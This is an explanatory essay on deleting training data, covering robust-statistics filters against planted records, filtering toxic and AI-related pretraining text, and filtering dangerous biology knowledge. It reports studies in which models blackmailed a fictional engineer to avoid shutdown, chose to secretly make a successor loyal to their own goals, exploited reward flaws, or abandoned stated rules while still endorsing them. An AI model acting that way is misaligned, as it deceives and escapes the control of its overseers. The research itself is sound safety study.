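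In the solution Diakonikolas and Kane describe, an algorithm needs to find only the groups of bad records that pull the estimate in a common direction, because scattered ones largely cancel out. Such a group can be detected because it raises the variance in that direction. If a share ε of the records moves the mean by δ, those records must lie δ/ε away on average, which adds about ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. In the example, this adds 1/0.01 = 100, while the variance of the good records alone is 1.

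The filter that uses this fact goes back to *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). One common version works like this:

1. Calculate the mean of the remaining records and the direction in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is about what good records should have, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, score each record by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
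4. Draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove every record that scores above it, and start again.

The guarantee comes from choosing the threshold at random. Each record's chance of removal is its score divided by the highest score, so the expected number of good or bad records removed is that group's total score divided by the highest score. If the bad records hold at least half of the total score, the filter removes, in expectation, no more good records than bad. A variant that reduces records' weights in proportion to their scores, instead of removing records, takes no more weight from good records than from bad with certainty. Diakonikolas and Kane also show that, with probability at least two-thirds, the good records lost over all the rounds stay within a small multiple of ε.

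If the example has a million records and 10,000 of them are bad, each bad record scores 99² = 9,801, because the mean has moved one unit towards it. The good records score 2 on average. The first round removes essentially all the bad records and, on average, about 200 good ones.

The guarantee depends on what the good records look like. *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) states that the filter's variance threshold has to be based on the variance of the uncorrupted records. If the 10,000 unusual records truthfully describe icy roads, then genuine data have a variance of about 100 in that direction, not 1. With a threshold set for that variance, the filter would remove nothing. If an engineer assumed a variance of 1 instead, the filter would remove all the records of ice and about 200 others, none of them errors. The data would be the same whether the unusual records were true or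 false, so the engineer has to use knowledge of roads to choose between 1 and 100.

Diakonikolas and Kane state the assumption as stability, meaning that deleting *any* small share of the good records leaves their mean and variance nearly unchanged. Every known robust method for estimating means in high dimensions uses this condition or a variant of it. For the ten stops, the assumption nearly settles whether the 72 was an error. If the 72 should have been 42, removing any one of the correct stops would move the mean by at most a third of a metre. If it was a real stop on ice, removing it moves the mean by 3.1 metres. Assuming that the good stops are stable to within half a metre therefore amounts to assuming that there was no ice. Even when the mean is stable, a rare failure rate may not be, since deleting 1% of the records can erase a failure that occurs 1% of the time.

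### From means to trained models

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the filter to model training. Its algorithm, SEVER, trains a model in the ordinary way, calculates the gradient of the loss on each record, and applies the filter to the gradients instead of the records. If the filter removes anything, SEVER retrains and repeats. The proof assumes that the gradients of the good records have bounded variance in every direction, which rules out data with very heavy tails. Under that assumption, the extra error grows with √ε but not with the number of weights.

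In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues planted bad records designed to do as much damage as possible. The simpler defences used rules such as removing the records with the largest loss, the largest gradient or the greatest distance from the mean.

| Task | No planted records | SEVER | Simpler defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam detection, 1% planted (share of errors) | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4–20.5% |
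| Drug activity, 10% planted (mean squared error) | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51–2.33 |

In the drug task, most of the simpler defences did worse than removing nothing, because they mostly deleted good records. This gave the planted records a larger share of the data and more influence over the model. Trimming by loss is also limited here because the planted records were coordinated, and coordinated bad records often have a lower loss than genuine ones once a model has learned from them.

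SEVER also needed several rounds. With 3% of the spam data planted, its error was as high as 13.5% after two rounds, because the model classified some planted emails correctly and SEVER detected them only after removing others. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4%.

These are strong results against sabotage, but the experiments are less reassuring about ordinary cleaning. Diakonikolas and colleagues knew the number of bad records and used it to decide how many to remove. In the drug task, they removed about twice as many records as they had planted, so at least about half of the deleted records must have been original data. They also judged the models by average error on a test set, which can hide a large loss of accuracy on some rare type of molecule.

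### Deleting without a stated share

Data Repair also removes an inconvenient minority of records, but none of these guarantees apply to it. The filter scores a record by its distance from the rest and stops when the variance looks normal. Data Repair selects records by how much their removal helps the model pass, and stops when the model passes. On a clean log, a correctly set filter removes little or nothing, while Data Repair keeps deleting genuine records as long as the model fails. The filter also treats unusually short and unusually long stops alike, because it squares the distances, whereas a developer trying to meet a braking limit has no reason to delete a short stop.

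The other difference is that deletion to specification doesn't begin with a value for ε. Without one, the deletion can grow until the answer comes out right, much as flexible rules for excluding outliers have produced false findings in psychology. With one, the arithmetic constrains what anyone can conclude. If a share q of the stops in a long log exceed the limit, and at most a share ε of the records are wrong in some unknown way, the rate among the correct records lies between

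(q − ε) / (1 − ε) and q / (1 − ε)

The log contains 1,000 wet-road stops, 100 of which ran over the limit, and the specification allows 5%. If an audit of the logging system had shown that at most 2% of entries were wrong, the rate among the correct ones would be between 8.2% and 10.2%. The car would fail whichever entries were wrong, so there would be no need to identify them.

The same formula also shows what a deletion implies. The lower bound reaches 5% only if ε is at least 5.3% and every wrong entry is a false long stop. This matches the number of deletions needed, since deleting 52 of the long stops leaves a rate just over 5% and deleting 53 leaves one just under it. A developer who deletes those 53 as errors is therefore claiming that more than half of the recorded long stops never happened. Testing that claim takes little work. If it were true, and an engineer picked five of the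 100 long stops at random and traced them to their original sensor files, the chance of all five being genuine would be only about 2%.

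## Deleting examples of bad conduct

Deleting examples of bad conduct from a chatbot's training text can be justified even if they are authentic, as with the forum posts about insulin. Tracing the examples to their source, as an engineer can with the long stops, therefore doesn't settle whether to delete them. The decision depends on whether deletion works and what else the model loses.

In experiments on small models, deleting examples of bad conduct helped much less than adding examples of good conduct, and in one case it made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

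### Imitation and recognition

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of general text. This produces a base model, which developers then turn into an assistant in post-training, using example conversations and rewards. The dispute is mainly about pretraining text.

Supporters of filtering argue that a base model imitates its training text, so less abuse in the data should mean less abuse in the output. They also consider post-training unreliable. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) argues that post-training suppresses harmful abilities without removing them, so developers should act before the model acquires them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of imitation to writing about AI. A model has read a great deal about AIs that deceive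 their makers or resist being switched off, so when it is told to act as an AI assistant, it may behave the way those texts lead it to expect an AI to behave. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means conduct at odds with what the developers intended.

The argument against deleting these examples is that a model has to know bad conduct to recognise and avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, point out that people often give offence because they don't know all the ways a remark can be toxic. Since post-training rarely erases what a model knows about toxicity, they suggest strengthening that knowledge and using it to steer the model away from toxic output.

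Both views could be right. A base model trained on more abusive text might produce more of it and also be easier to correct. How well filtering seems to work would then depend on whether one tests the model before or after correcting it.

### Putting toxic text back

Evidence that filtering has drawbacks is several years old. According to Li and colleagues' summary, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre and colleagues, 2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues reported that the banned-word list behind C4, a large collection of web pages, removed text in minority dialects and text about minority identities more often than other text. A list of words can't distinguish a slur from a group's own use of the same word. Stranisci and Hardmeier, who counted the people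 mentioned in the text that newer filters remove, add that most developers keep their filtering methods private, which makes such checks hard to repeat.

Li and colleagues took the opposite approach and added toxic text on purpose. They reasoned that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts must share directions in its internal activity. They measure the entanglement of concept i as

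Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where vᵢ is a vector of length 1 that points in the concept's direction. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the network's activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along some other concept. In a toy network with 12 concepts and four dimensions, the best possible arrangement would have an entanglement of √(8/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43. Concepts that were rare in the toy network's training data were more entangled than the others, and became less so as the researchers supplied more examples. If filtering makes toxicity rare, then, correcting a model for toxicity may damage unrelated abilities.

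To test this on language models, the researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights, on C4 plus text from 4chan, a forum known for unrestricted discussion. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%, with two training runs for each mixture. They then tried several corrections. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP).

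| Correction | Toxigen, C4 only | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RTP, C4 only | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on preference pairs | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

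Steering finds the parts of the network whose activity best separates toxic from harmless text, and pushes that activity in the harmless direction as the model generates text. Compared with the model trained only on C4, the model also trained on 4chan was more toxic before any correction, as supporters of filtering would predict, but less toxic after every correction. With steering, the benefit was largest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data, and shrank at higher proportions.

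The comparison under strong steering overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and this effect was larger for the 4chan model. Its loss rose to 3.23, against 2.88 for the C4 model. It is fairer to compare the strongly steered C4 model with the 4chan model under medium steering, which had a loss of 2.85. The 4chan model still did much better on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on the other test (14.3 against 13.3). The result for preference pairs is more convincing, because the toxicity scores differ widely while the losses are nearly equal, at 2.73 and 2.71.

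Li and colleagues describe their work as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, which seems too strong. The models were tiny and trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Those with 4chan data were also trained on more text in total, because the researchers added it to a fixed amount of C4. C4 contains almost no toxic text, so the experiment compares training on almost none with training on some, whereas a developer filtering an ordinary web crawl usually starts with some and is deciding whether to reduce it.

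### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini and colleagues tested deletion more directly, on models with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and pretrained models on different selections of these pages. After the same safety post-training, the models all complied with almost no harmful requests. To test whether this safe behavior would last, the researchers fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems and tried harmful requests again.

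| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages, unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scored 0, plus rewritten pages scored 1–3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on pages scored 4–5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons based on those pages | 20.0% |

Deleting everything but the safest pages made the model slightly less safe than leaving the data alone. Maini and colleagues think this was because the model had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. Rewriting the harmful pages instead of deleting them made the model safer. When they also added a warning tag to harmful passages in pretraining, and had the finished model avoid continuations likely to produce the tag, the rate of unsafe responses fell to about 8%.

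In one of the paper's examples of what the safety score can catch, a web page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with two of the victims still hanging, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The page may be entirely accurate, but a filter that kept only the safest pages would delete it. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings are a painful part of the country's history. The subject remains, but the opening of the conversation gives neither the city nor the year. Rewriting can therefore lose evidence too, though less visibly than deletion. The models' scores on standard benchmarks held up, but those benchmarks probably don't test knowledge of the Duluth lynchings.

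*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, supports the warning about deletion. It used the same model size and the same rewritten data but varied when the rewritten pages first appeared. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. The safest base models were trained only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, with the rewritten pages introduced after that. The safe-only model also answered 6.0% of TriviaQA's factual recall questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the rewritten pages from the start. The average gap over seven benchmarks was about one point, so a developer who looked at the average would miss the larger gap on TriviaQA. The two studies share researchers, data and model design, so the second is not an independent replication.

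### Filtering what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the largest of these deletion experiments. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material in a stage called midtraining. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove nearly all discussion of AI. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of the midtraining documents, and the researchers replaced these by repeating documents that had passed.

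Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus documents written by other language models, which made up about 1% of the total. For one model, these documents described AIs that behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and for the other, AIs that considered behaving badly and chose not to. They were written as news articles, research papers, stories and film plots.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI must design its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503, based on a textbook, had no matching documents and served as a held-out test. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The prompt for the post-trained models included an instruction to be helpful,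 honest and harmless.

| Training text | Base model | Base model, held-out | Post-trained | Post-trained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Unfiltered + badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Unfiltered + well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Filtered + well-behaved AIs | 4% | 4% | 7% | 6% |

Filtering lowered the base model's rate from 45% to 31%, and the held-out result shows that the drop wasn't limited to one set of questions. But adding documents about well-behaved AIs, without filtering, lowered the rate to 9%. With those documents included, filtering lowered the rate by another five points in the base model and about two after post-training. On its own, filtering lowered the rate after post-training by 4 to 10 points, depending on how the researchers worded the prompt.

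The row for badly behaved AIs is the strangest. Training on those documents made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training it did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered models. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with 4chan data, and Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that bad examples early in training may give post-training a clearer target. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, at about $35,000 each, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

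A multiple-choice test is also a weak guide to what an AI would do with real tools and opportunities. OLMo 2 7B, a similar-sized model trained by other developers without any of these documents, chose the misaligned option on only 8% of the first set of questions under the same instruction. More thorough ordinary training can apparently reach the same score. When Tice and colleagues used more general fiction as the good examples, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a friendly AI companion, it had much less effect than the documents about high-stakes choices.

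### What the blocklist removed

The blocklist deleted any document that contained one of about 220 terms. The terms included the names of fictional AIs such as HAL 9000, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and research groups such as Redwood Research, as well as technical terms such as "large language models". It also deleted documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". Tice and colleagues designed it to catch all 230 documents they had labelled as describing conflict between humans and AIs or similar beings, while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The flagged documents included a news report on a public discussion of military AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course.

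Much of the deleted text was fiction or speculation, but the list also covered technical reports of real failures, such as models exploiting flaws in their reward signals. Such reports are genuine evidence about AI systems. OpenAI's account of its goblin problem and Tice and colleagues' own paper would both have been deleted for naming OpenAI.

A model trained without such reports has less information to use when someone asks it how AI systems fail. That is a loss if the developers also want to use it to check other AI systems. The filtered model's average on seven general benchmarks fell only from 49% to 48%, but none of those benchmarks focuses on AI failures. On personality tests, its answers were closer to random than the unfiltered model's. Tice and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

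The breadth of the list also makes the result hard to interpret. The 14-point improvement could come from removing stories about murderous robots, true reports of failures, or neutral articles about machine learning. A developer who wanted to keep the reports could find out which by filtering each kind separately. Tice and colleagues say that their blocklist is probably unsuitable for production use. They chose it to answer a scientific question and accepted that it would remove harmless documents.

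### Larger models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the filtering experiment on a larger model. But researchers have tried adding documents at larger scale, with mixed results.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then underwent reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the first two versions did about equally well, and at least as well as the third.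 On tests in which the model acted as an agent, the three versions' averages did not clearly differ.

OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the subject of AI misconduct more prominent to the model, which then learned good conduct more efficiently. If so, reading about bad conduct did no lasting harm in this experiment, which weakens the case for filtering.

Anthropic had more success with different documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. It concludes that safety training had covered ordinary chat but not situations where the model could use tools, and that there the model relied on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, probably including science fiction. This is the imitation argument, but Anthropic's remedy was to add text. Training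 on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that act admirably, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents about principles lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless conduct.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried removing bad examples from fine-tuning data. They generated about 10,000 conversations in which an AI had a chance to misbehave, and kept only those in which it didn't. Training on these lowered the rate of misconduct in similar tests from 22% to 15%. When they generated responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets showed only good conduct, so the difference came from what the examples contained. A related study from Anthropic found that training a model on documents about its specification made later fine-tuning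 more effective at every amount of fine-tuning data tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

The two companies' experiments differ in the documents, the later training and the models, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results. OpenAI's version had no safety training for the documents to reinforce, which may partly explain them.

### Bad examples late in training

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a serious weakness in the approach of adding documents. They invented a shipping office where an AI assigns crews to voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model with 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of text about AIs that follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples of the task in which both policies led to the same crew. When the policies later called for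 different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the AI violated the charter by choosing the cheaper crew. The rate fell to 13%. But when asked about the charter in conversation, the two models described and endorsed it about equally, so a developer who tested them only by asking about their values would have passed both.

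Baines and colleagues didn't test deletion, but their result suggests it would help most late in training. There, 164 contrary demonstrations outweighed a far larger body of earlier text, so removing them would presumably have done more than any amount of filtering in the earlier stage. This fits Rosser and Lee's test with risky financial advice, where filtering with a language model caught nearly all the bad fine-tuning records and eliminated the misaligned answers.

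In Tice and colleagues' study, documents about badly behaved AIs seemed to reduce misalignment after post-training when they were spread throughout pretraining and midtraining. When the researchers added them only in midtraining, or in a short extra stage after it, the base model chose the misaligned option 67% and 74% of the time, respectively. After post-training, both figures were still about 42%, compared with 34% for the model without the documents. Filtering early text also didn't protect against bad examples later. After fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all four main models became broadly misaligned, including the filtered one and the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

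A developer whose assistant breaks a conduct rule has good reason to look for bad demonstrations in the fine-tuning data and delete them. The case for deleting descriptions of bad conduct from pretraining text is much weaker, because adding or rewriting documents worked better in every direct comparison and kept more of the evidence. But those comparisons all used models with 1.7 to 6.9 billion weights, and none included the reinforcement learning that developers now use to train reasoning models. In OpenAI's larger test, that kind of training mostly erased the effect of the added documents, and it might do the same to the effect of filtering.

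## Deleting true but dangerous knowledge

Filtering pretraining data seems to work better for removing a body of facts than for preventing bad conduct. When the filter targets facts, nobody disputes that the deleted records are true. Deleting them seems to conflict with a well-known theorem in decision theory, under which a rational agent never expects to gain by ignoring free evidence.

### Good's theorem and its missing opponent

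The statistician I. J. Good published the proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs it and traces similar arguments back to Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson, decades earlier. An agent has to choose among acts A₁, A₂ and so on, without knowing which of the hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on is true. Act j is worth uᵢⱼ if hypothesis i is true. Before choosing, the agent can make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. Good showed that

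Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best act for each result, while on the right it picks one act for all results. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still choose that same act every time. It is larger unless a single act is best for every result.

Suppose a vaccine maker has to choose between two strains for next winter, each equally likely to become the common one. The right choice yields 100 units of benefit and the wrong one yields none, so guessing yields 50 on average. If a model trained on viral sequences predicts the right strain 80% of the time, following it yields 80 on average. If the model were right only half the time, following it would still yield 50, so using it would be no worse than guessing.

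Good extended the argument to evidence an agent already holds, since looking up a record is also an observation. By that reasoning, deleting genuine failures from the radio log is a mistake.

According to Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now*, the proof requires that making the observation not affect any event on which the success of the available acts depends. That condition can fail when other people are involved. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) cites a 1984 result by the philosopher Brian Skyrms that the guarantee fails in games, where extra information can lower expected utility.

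Suppose that anyone can download the vaccine maker's model, and that training it on viral sequences raises the probability of a deliberate outbreak by a small amount d. An outbreak would be a loss of 10,000 units. The sequences still add 30 units to the value of the vaccine decision, but they also add an expected loss of 10,000 × d, so keeping them is worthwhile only if d is below 0.3 percentage points. Applying Good's theorem here amounts to assuming that d is zero, which is safe for a radio link but not for knowledge that other people can exploit.

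So the theorem doesn't rule out the deletion, but it implies that the 30 units are a real loss. The developer has to argue that the added safety is worth more.

### A filter for biology papers

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of deletion on language models with 6.9 billion weights in *Deep Ignorance*. Their harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge was the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam that experts wrote about topics close to bioweapons research.

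The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 papers in the target area. Documents with at least two of the terms go to the second stage, a small classifier that estimates how likely they are to contain the target knowledge. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the compute needed to train a model.

The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and deletes everything the blocklist catches. This removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter late stage with more scientific text. The weak version deletes the same documents in pretraining but uses the classifier in the late stage, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. The classifier therefore kept about 47% of the late-stage documents that the blocklist alone would have deleted.

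O'Brien and colleagues also tried using the classifier in both stages of training. The table compares scores on the exam, where guessing gives 25%, with the average score on four general tests.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in late stage | Exam, multiple choice | Exam, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
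| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the models could not compare the answer options, all the filters reduced their scores to about chance. General ability stayed roughly the same. The model in the last row did about as well on the exam as the one in the second, so deleting the extra documents that the blocklist removed on its own added almost no benefit.

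Even the classifier was set to delete generously, rejecting any document with a passage that had more than about a 1% chance of containing the target knowledge. With the threshold at 50%, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. At that threshold, the classifier rejected only about one in nine of the documents the blocklist had caught, those it rated more likely than not to contain the target knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues left the model trained with that threshold out of their main tests, so it isn't clear whether such a narrow deletion would have been enough.

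The two-stage filter removed some plainly irrelevant documents. A random sample included an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, a news item on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. A model can easily do without those, but the medical losses are more serious. The same sample included a study of immune cells from hepatitis B patients and a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease, and the blocklist includes the terms "inactivated vaccine" and "virological surveillance".

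### Whether the model is ignorant or just bad at exams

A specification that requires ignorance is easy to test badly, because a model's score could be high or low for reasons other than what it knows. On the original WMDP-Bio exam, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when they were given only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly that way, which left 868 for the multiple-choice scores in the table.

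The researchers also tested whether the filter had removed so many exam-like documents that the model no longer knew how to take a test. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 general multiple-choice questions. Both models improved by about two points on the biology exam, but the gap between them remained roughly ten points, which suggests that the filtered model had not learned the material.

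This success seems at odds with the experiments in which models pretrained without toxic or harmful text were no safer, or less safe, after further training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the kind of harm the filtering is meant to prevent. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or go along with a harmful request, but it does need it to state a scientific fact, which may appear in only a small share of the training documents. If they are right, filtering is well suited to preventing harms that depend on specific, hard-to-guess information, but poorly suited to shaping manners and motives. They offer this as speculation, though it fits the results so far.

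### Deleting words instead of documents

A web page praising hydroponic farming may mention salmonella once. A document filter has to keep or remove the whole page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing only the offending tokens.

Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried instead to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge of biology. A classifier used the text on both sides of each token to identify the medical ones, since "virus" can mean an infection or a computer program. They then either replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder or left them visible but did not train the model to predict them.

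To compare the two approaches fairly, Rathi and Radford varied how much they removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and trained a model of 521 million weights each time. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical papers, those with token filtering were better at predicting biology papers. But token filtering still weakened biology slightly, as the largest token-filtered models did slightly worse on biology exam questions and about the same in other subjects.

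Rathi and Radford measure the effect on medicine as a compute slowdown, the ratio of the training compute a filtered model used to the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, hiding the tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, while document filtering gave about 30. Both figures grew with model size.

When Rathi and Radford asked the models common health questions after the deletion, the models often answered with fluent nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A developer would want such a model to decline medical questions, but it couldn't learn to if the previous section's argument is right that a model has to know bad material to recognise it.

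Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model that had never seen the medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So the way a developer deletes knowledge can affect how well the model learns to refuse questions about it while still answering others.

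Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text consists largely of ordinary words, so it gives no such cue. The cue is also crude, and the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control within the removed area. If virology were filtered this way, the model would probably struggle to refuse dangerous questions about viruses while answering harmless ones.

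Another reason they call filtering a "blunt instrument" is that the classifier identifies text *about* medicine, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model good at medicine. Its labels also differed from their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and when they added random mistakes, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

### Protein models without viruses

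Language models learn about viruses from people's descriptions of them, while biological models learn from the sequences themselves. Filtering the training data has been the usual safeguard for biological models. It was used for Evo 2 and for ESM3-open, a protein model whose training data leave out a large set of viral proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues measured the effect of such exclusions by training models with and without them. The models had from 8 million to 3 billion weights and used the design of ESM-2, which reads a protein as a string of amino acids and learns to fill in hidden ones. The team defined nested tiers of exclusion and trained models using the four widest.

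| Tier | Proteins removed | Number | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| 2 | Those from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| 3 | Those from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

Two narrower tiers, for listed pathogens of concern and for influenza A, served only to sort the test proteins. About four-fifths of the proteins in tier 0 are non-viral proteins included because they resemble viral ones.

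In one test, a model predicts how mutations change a protein. Maiwald and colleagues compared the model's ranking of mutations with the measured ranking in each of 217 laboratory data sets, or assays, which record the effects of many mutations. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. For the 3-billion-weight model, removing all viral proteins (tier 1) lowered the average correlation on the 31 viral assays by 0.124. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised this average by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On the 186 non-viral assays, the gain was almost the same with and without filtering.

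Performance at filling in hidden amino acids in non-viral proteins hardly changed either. The average loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's, so the probability given to the right amino acid typically changed by less than 1%. Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether the change fell within 0.02 nats, a margin small enough to count as zero, and found that it did. That is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, which can happen because a test is too weak.

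In a third test, predicting which parts of a folded protein touch, the largest filtered model did 0.6 percentage points better on non-viral proteins. More evidence can't hurt the ideal agent in Good's theorem, but a real network has limited capacity and training steps. One possible reason for the improvement is that viral proteins had been competing with the others for both.

Most of the damage was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On the six retrovirus assays, out of 31 viral assays, the correlation dropped by 0.342. Those six account for more than half of the total drop, and retroviruses are the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any drop. On nine assays of the influenza family, the correlation fell by 0.018. In the test with hidden amino acids, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the damage among the families with enough test sequences.

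The unfiltered models predicted retroviral proteins better than those of any other viral family, which is probably why performance on them fell the most after the deletion. Most of the performance loss in the hidden-amino-acid test was therefore on viruses that infect humans but aren't on the control lists of dangerous pathogens. That matters a lot for someone studying HIV, but the deletion seems to have done very little to guard against an influenza pandemic, at least in these models, which were weak on viruses to begin with.

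Wider deletion also brought diminishing returns. At 650 million weights, tier 0 removed 42 times as many proteins as tier 3, but the increase in loss on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large (0.161 against 0.102 nats). With the narrower tiers, the damage stayed mostly within the families the filter removed. A developer worried about a few families could therefore exclude only those and largely preserve what the model learns about the rest of virology. Each model was trained only once, so small differences between these figures may not mean much.

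### What virology and vaccine work lose

Viruses mutate quickly, and the mutations can affect how easily they spread and which hosts they infect. Public-health laboratories have to recognise new variants, and vaccine designers want to know which mutations a virus could tolerate, because those are the ones that might let it escape a vaccine. The mutation test that Maiwald and colleagues used is close to the vaccine designers' task.

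In *ViroBench*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 66 DNA and RNA models on viral tasks such as identifying a sequence's family and predicting its host. They classified 38 of the models as having no viruses in their training data and only eight as covering a diverse range. Many developers were probably interested in other genomes, but the result for a virologist is the same as if the developers had filtered the viruses out.

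Making a model bigger didn't make up for narrow data. When Ye and colleagues trained a small model on sequences from a wide range of organisms, it outperformed its much larger original version by 67.5%. All kinds of models also did worse on viruses from unfamiliar groups or later years, which are the ones that surveillance most needs to identify. Ye and colleagues didn't compare otherwise identical models with and without viral data, so they couldn't measure how much excluding that data reduces performance. But their results, together with the finding that models mostly don't learn about one viral family from data on others, suggest that researchers who work on an excluded family can't expect a larger model to compensate for the missing data.

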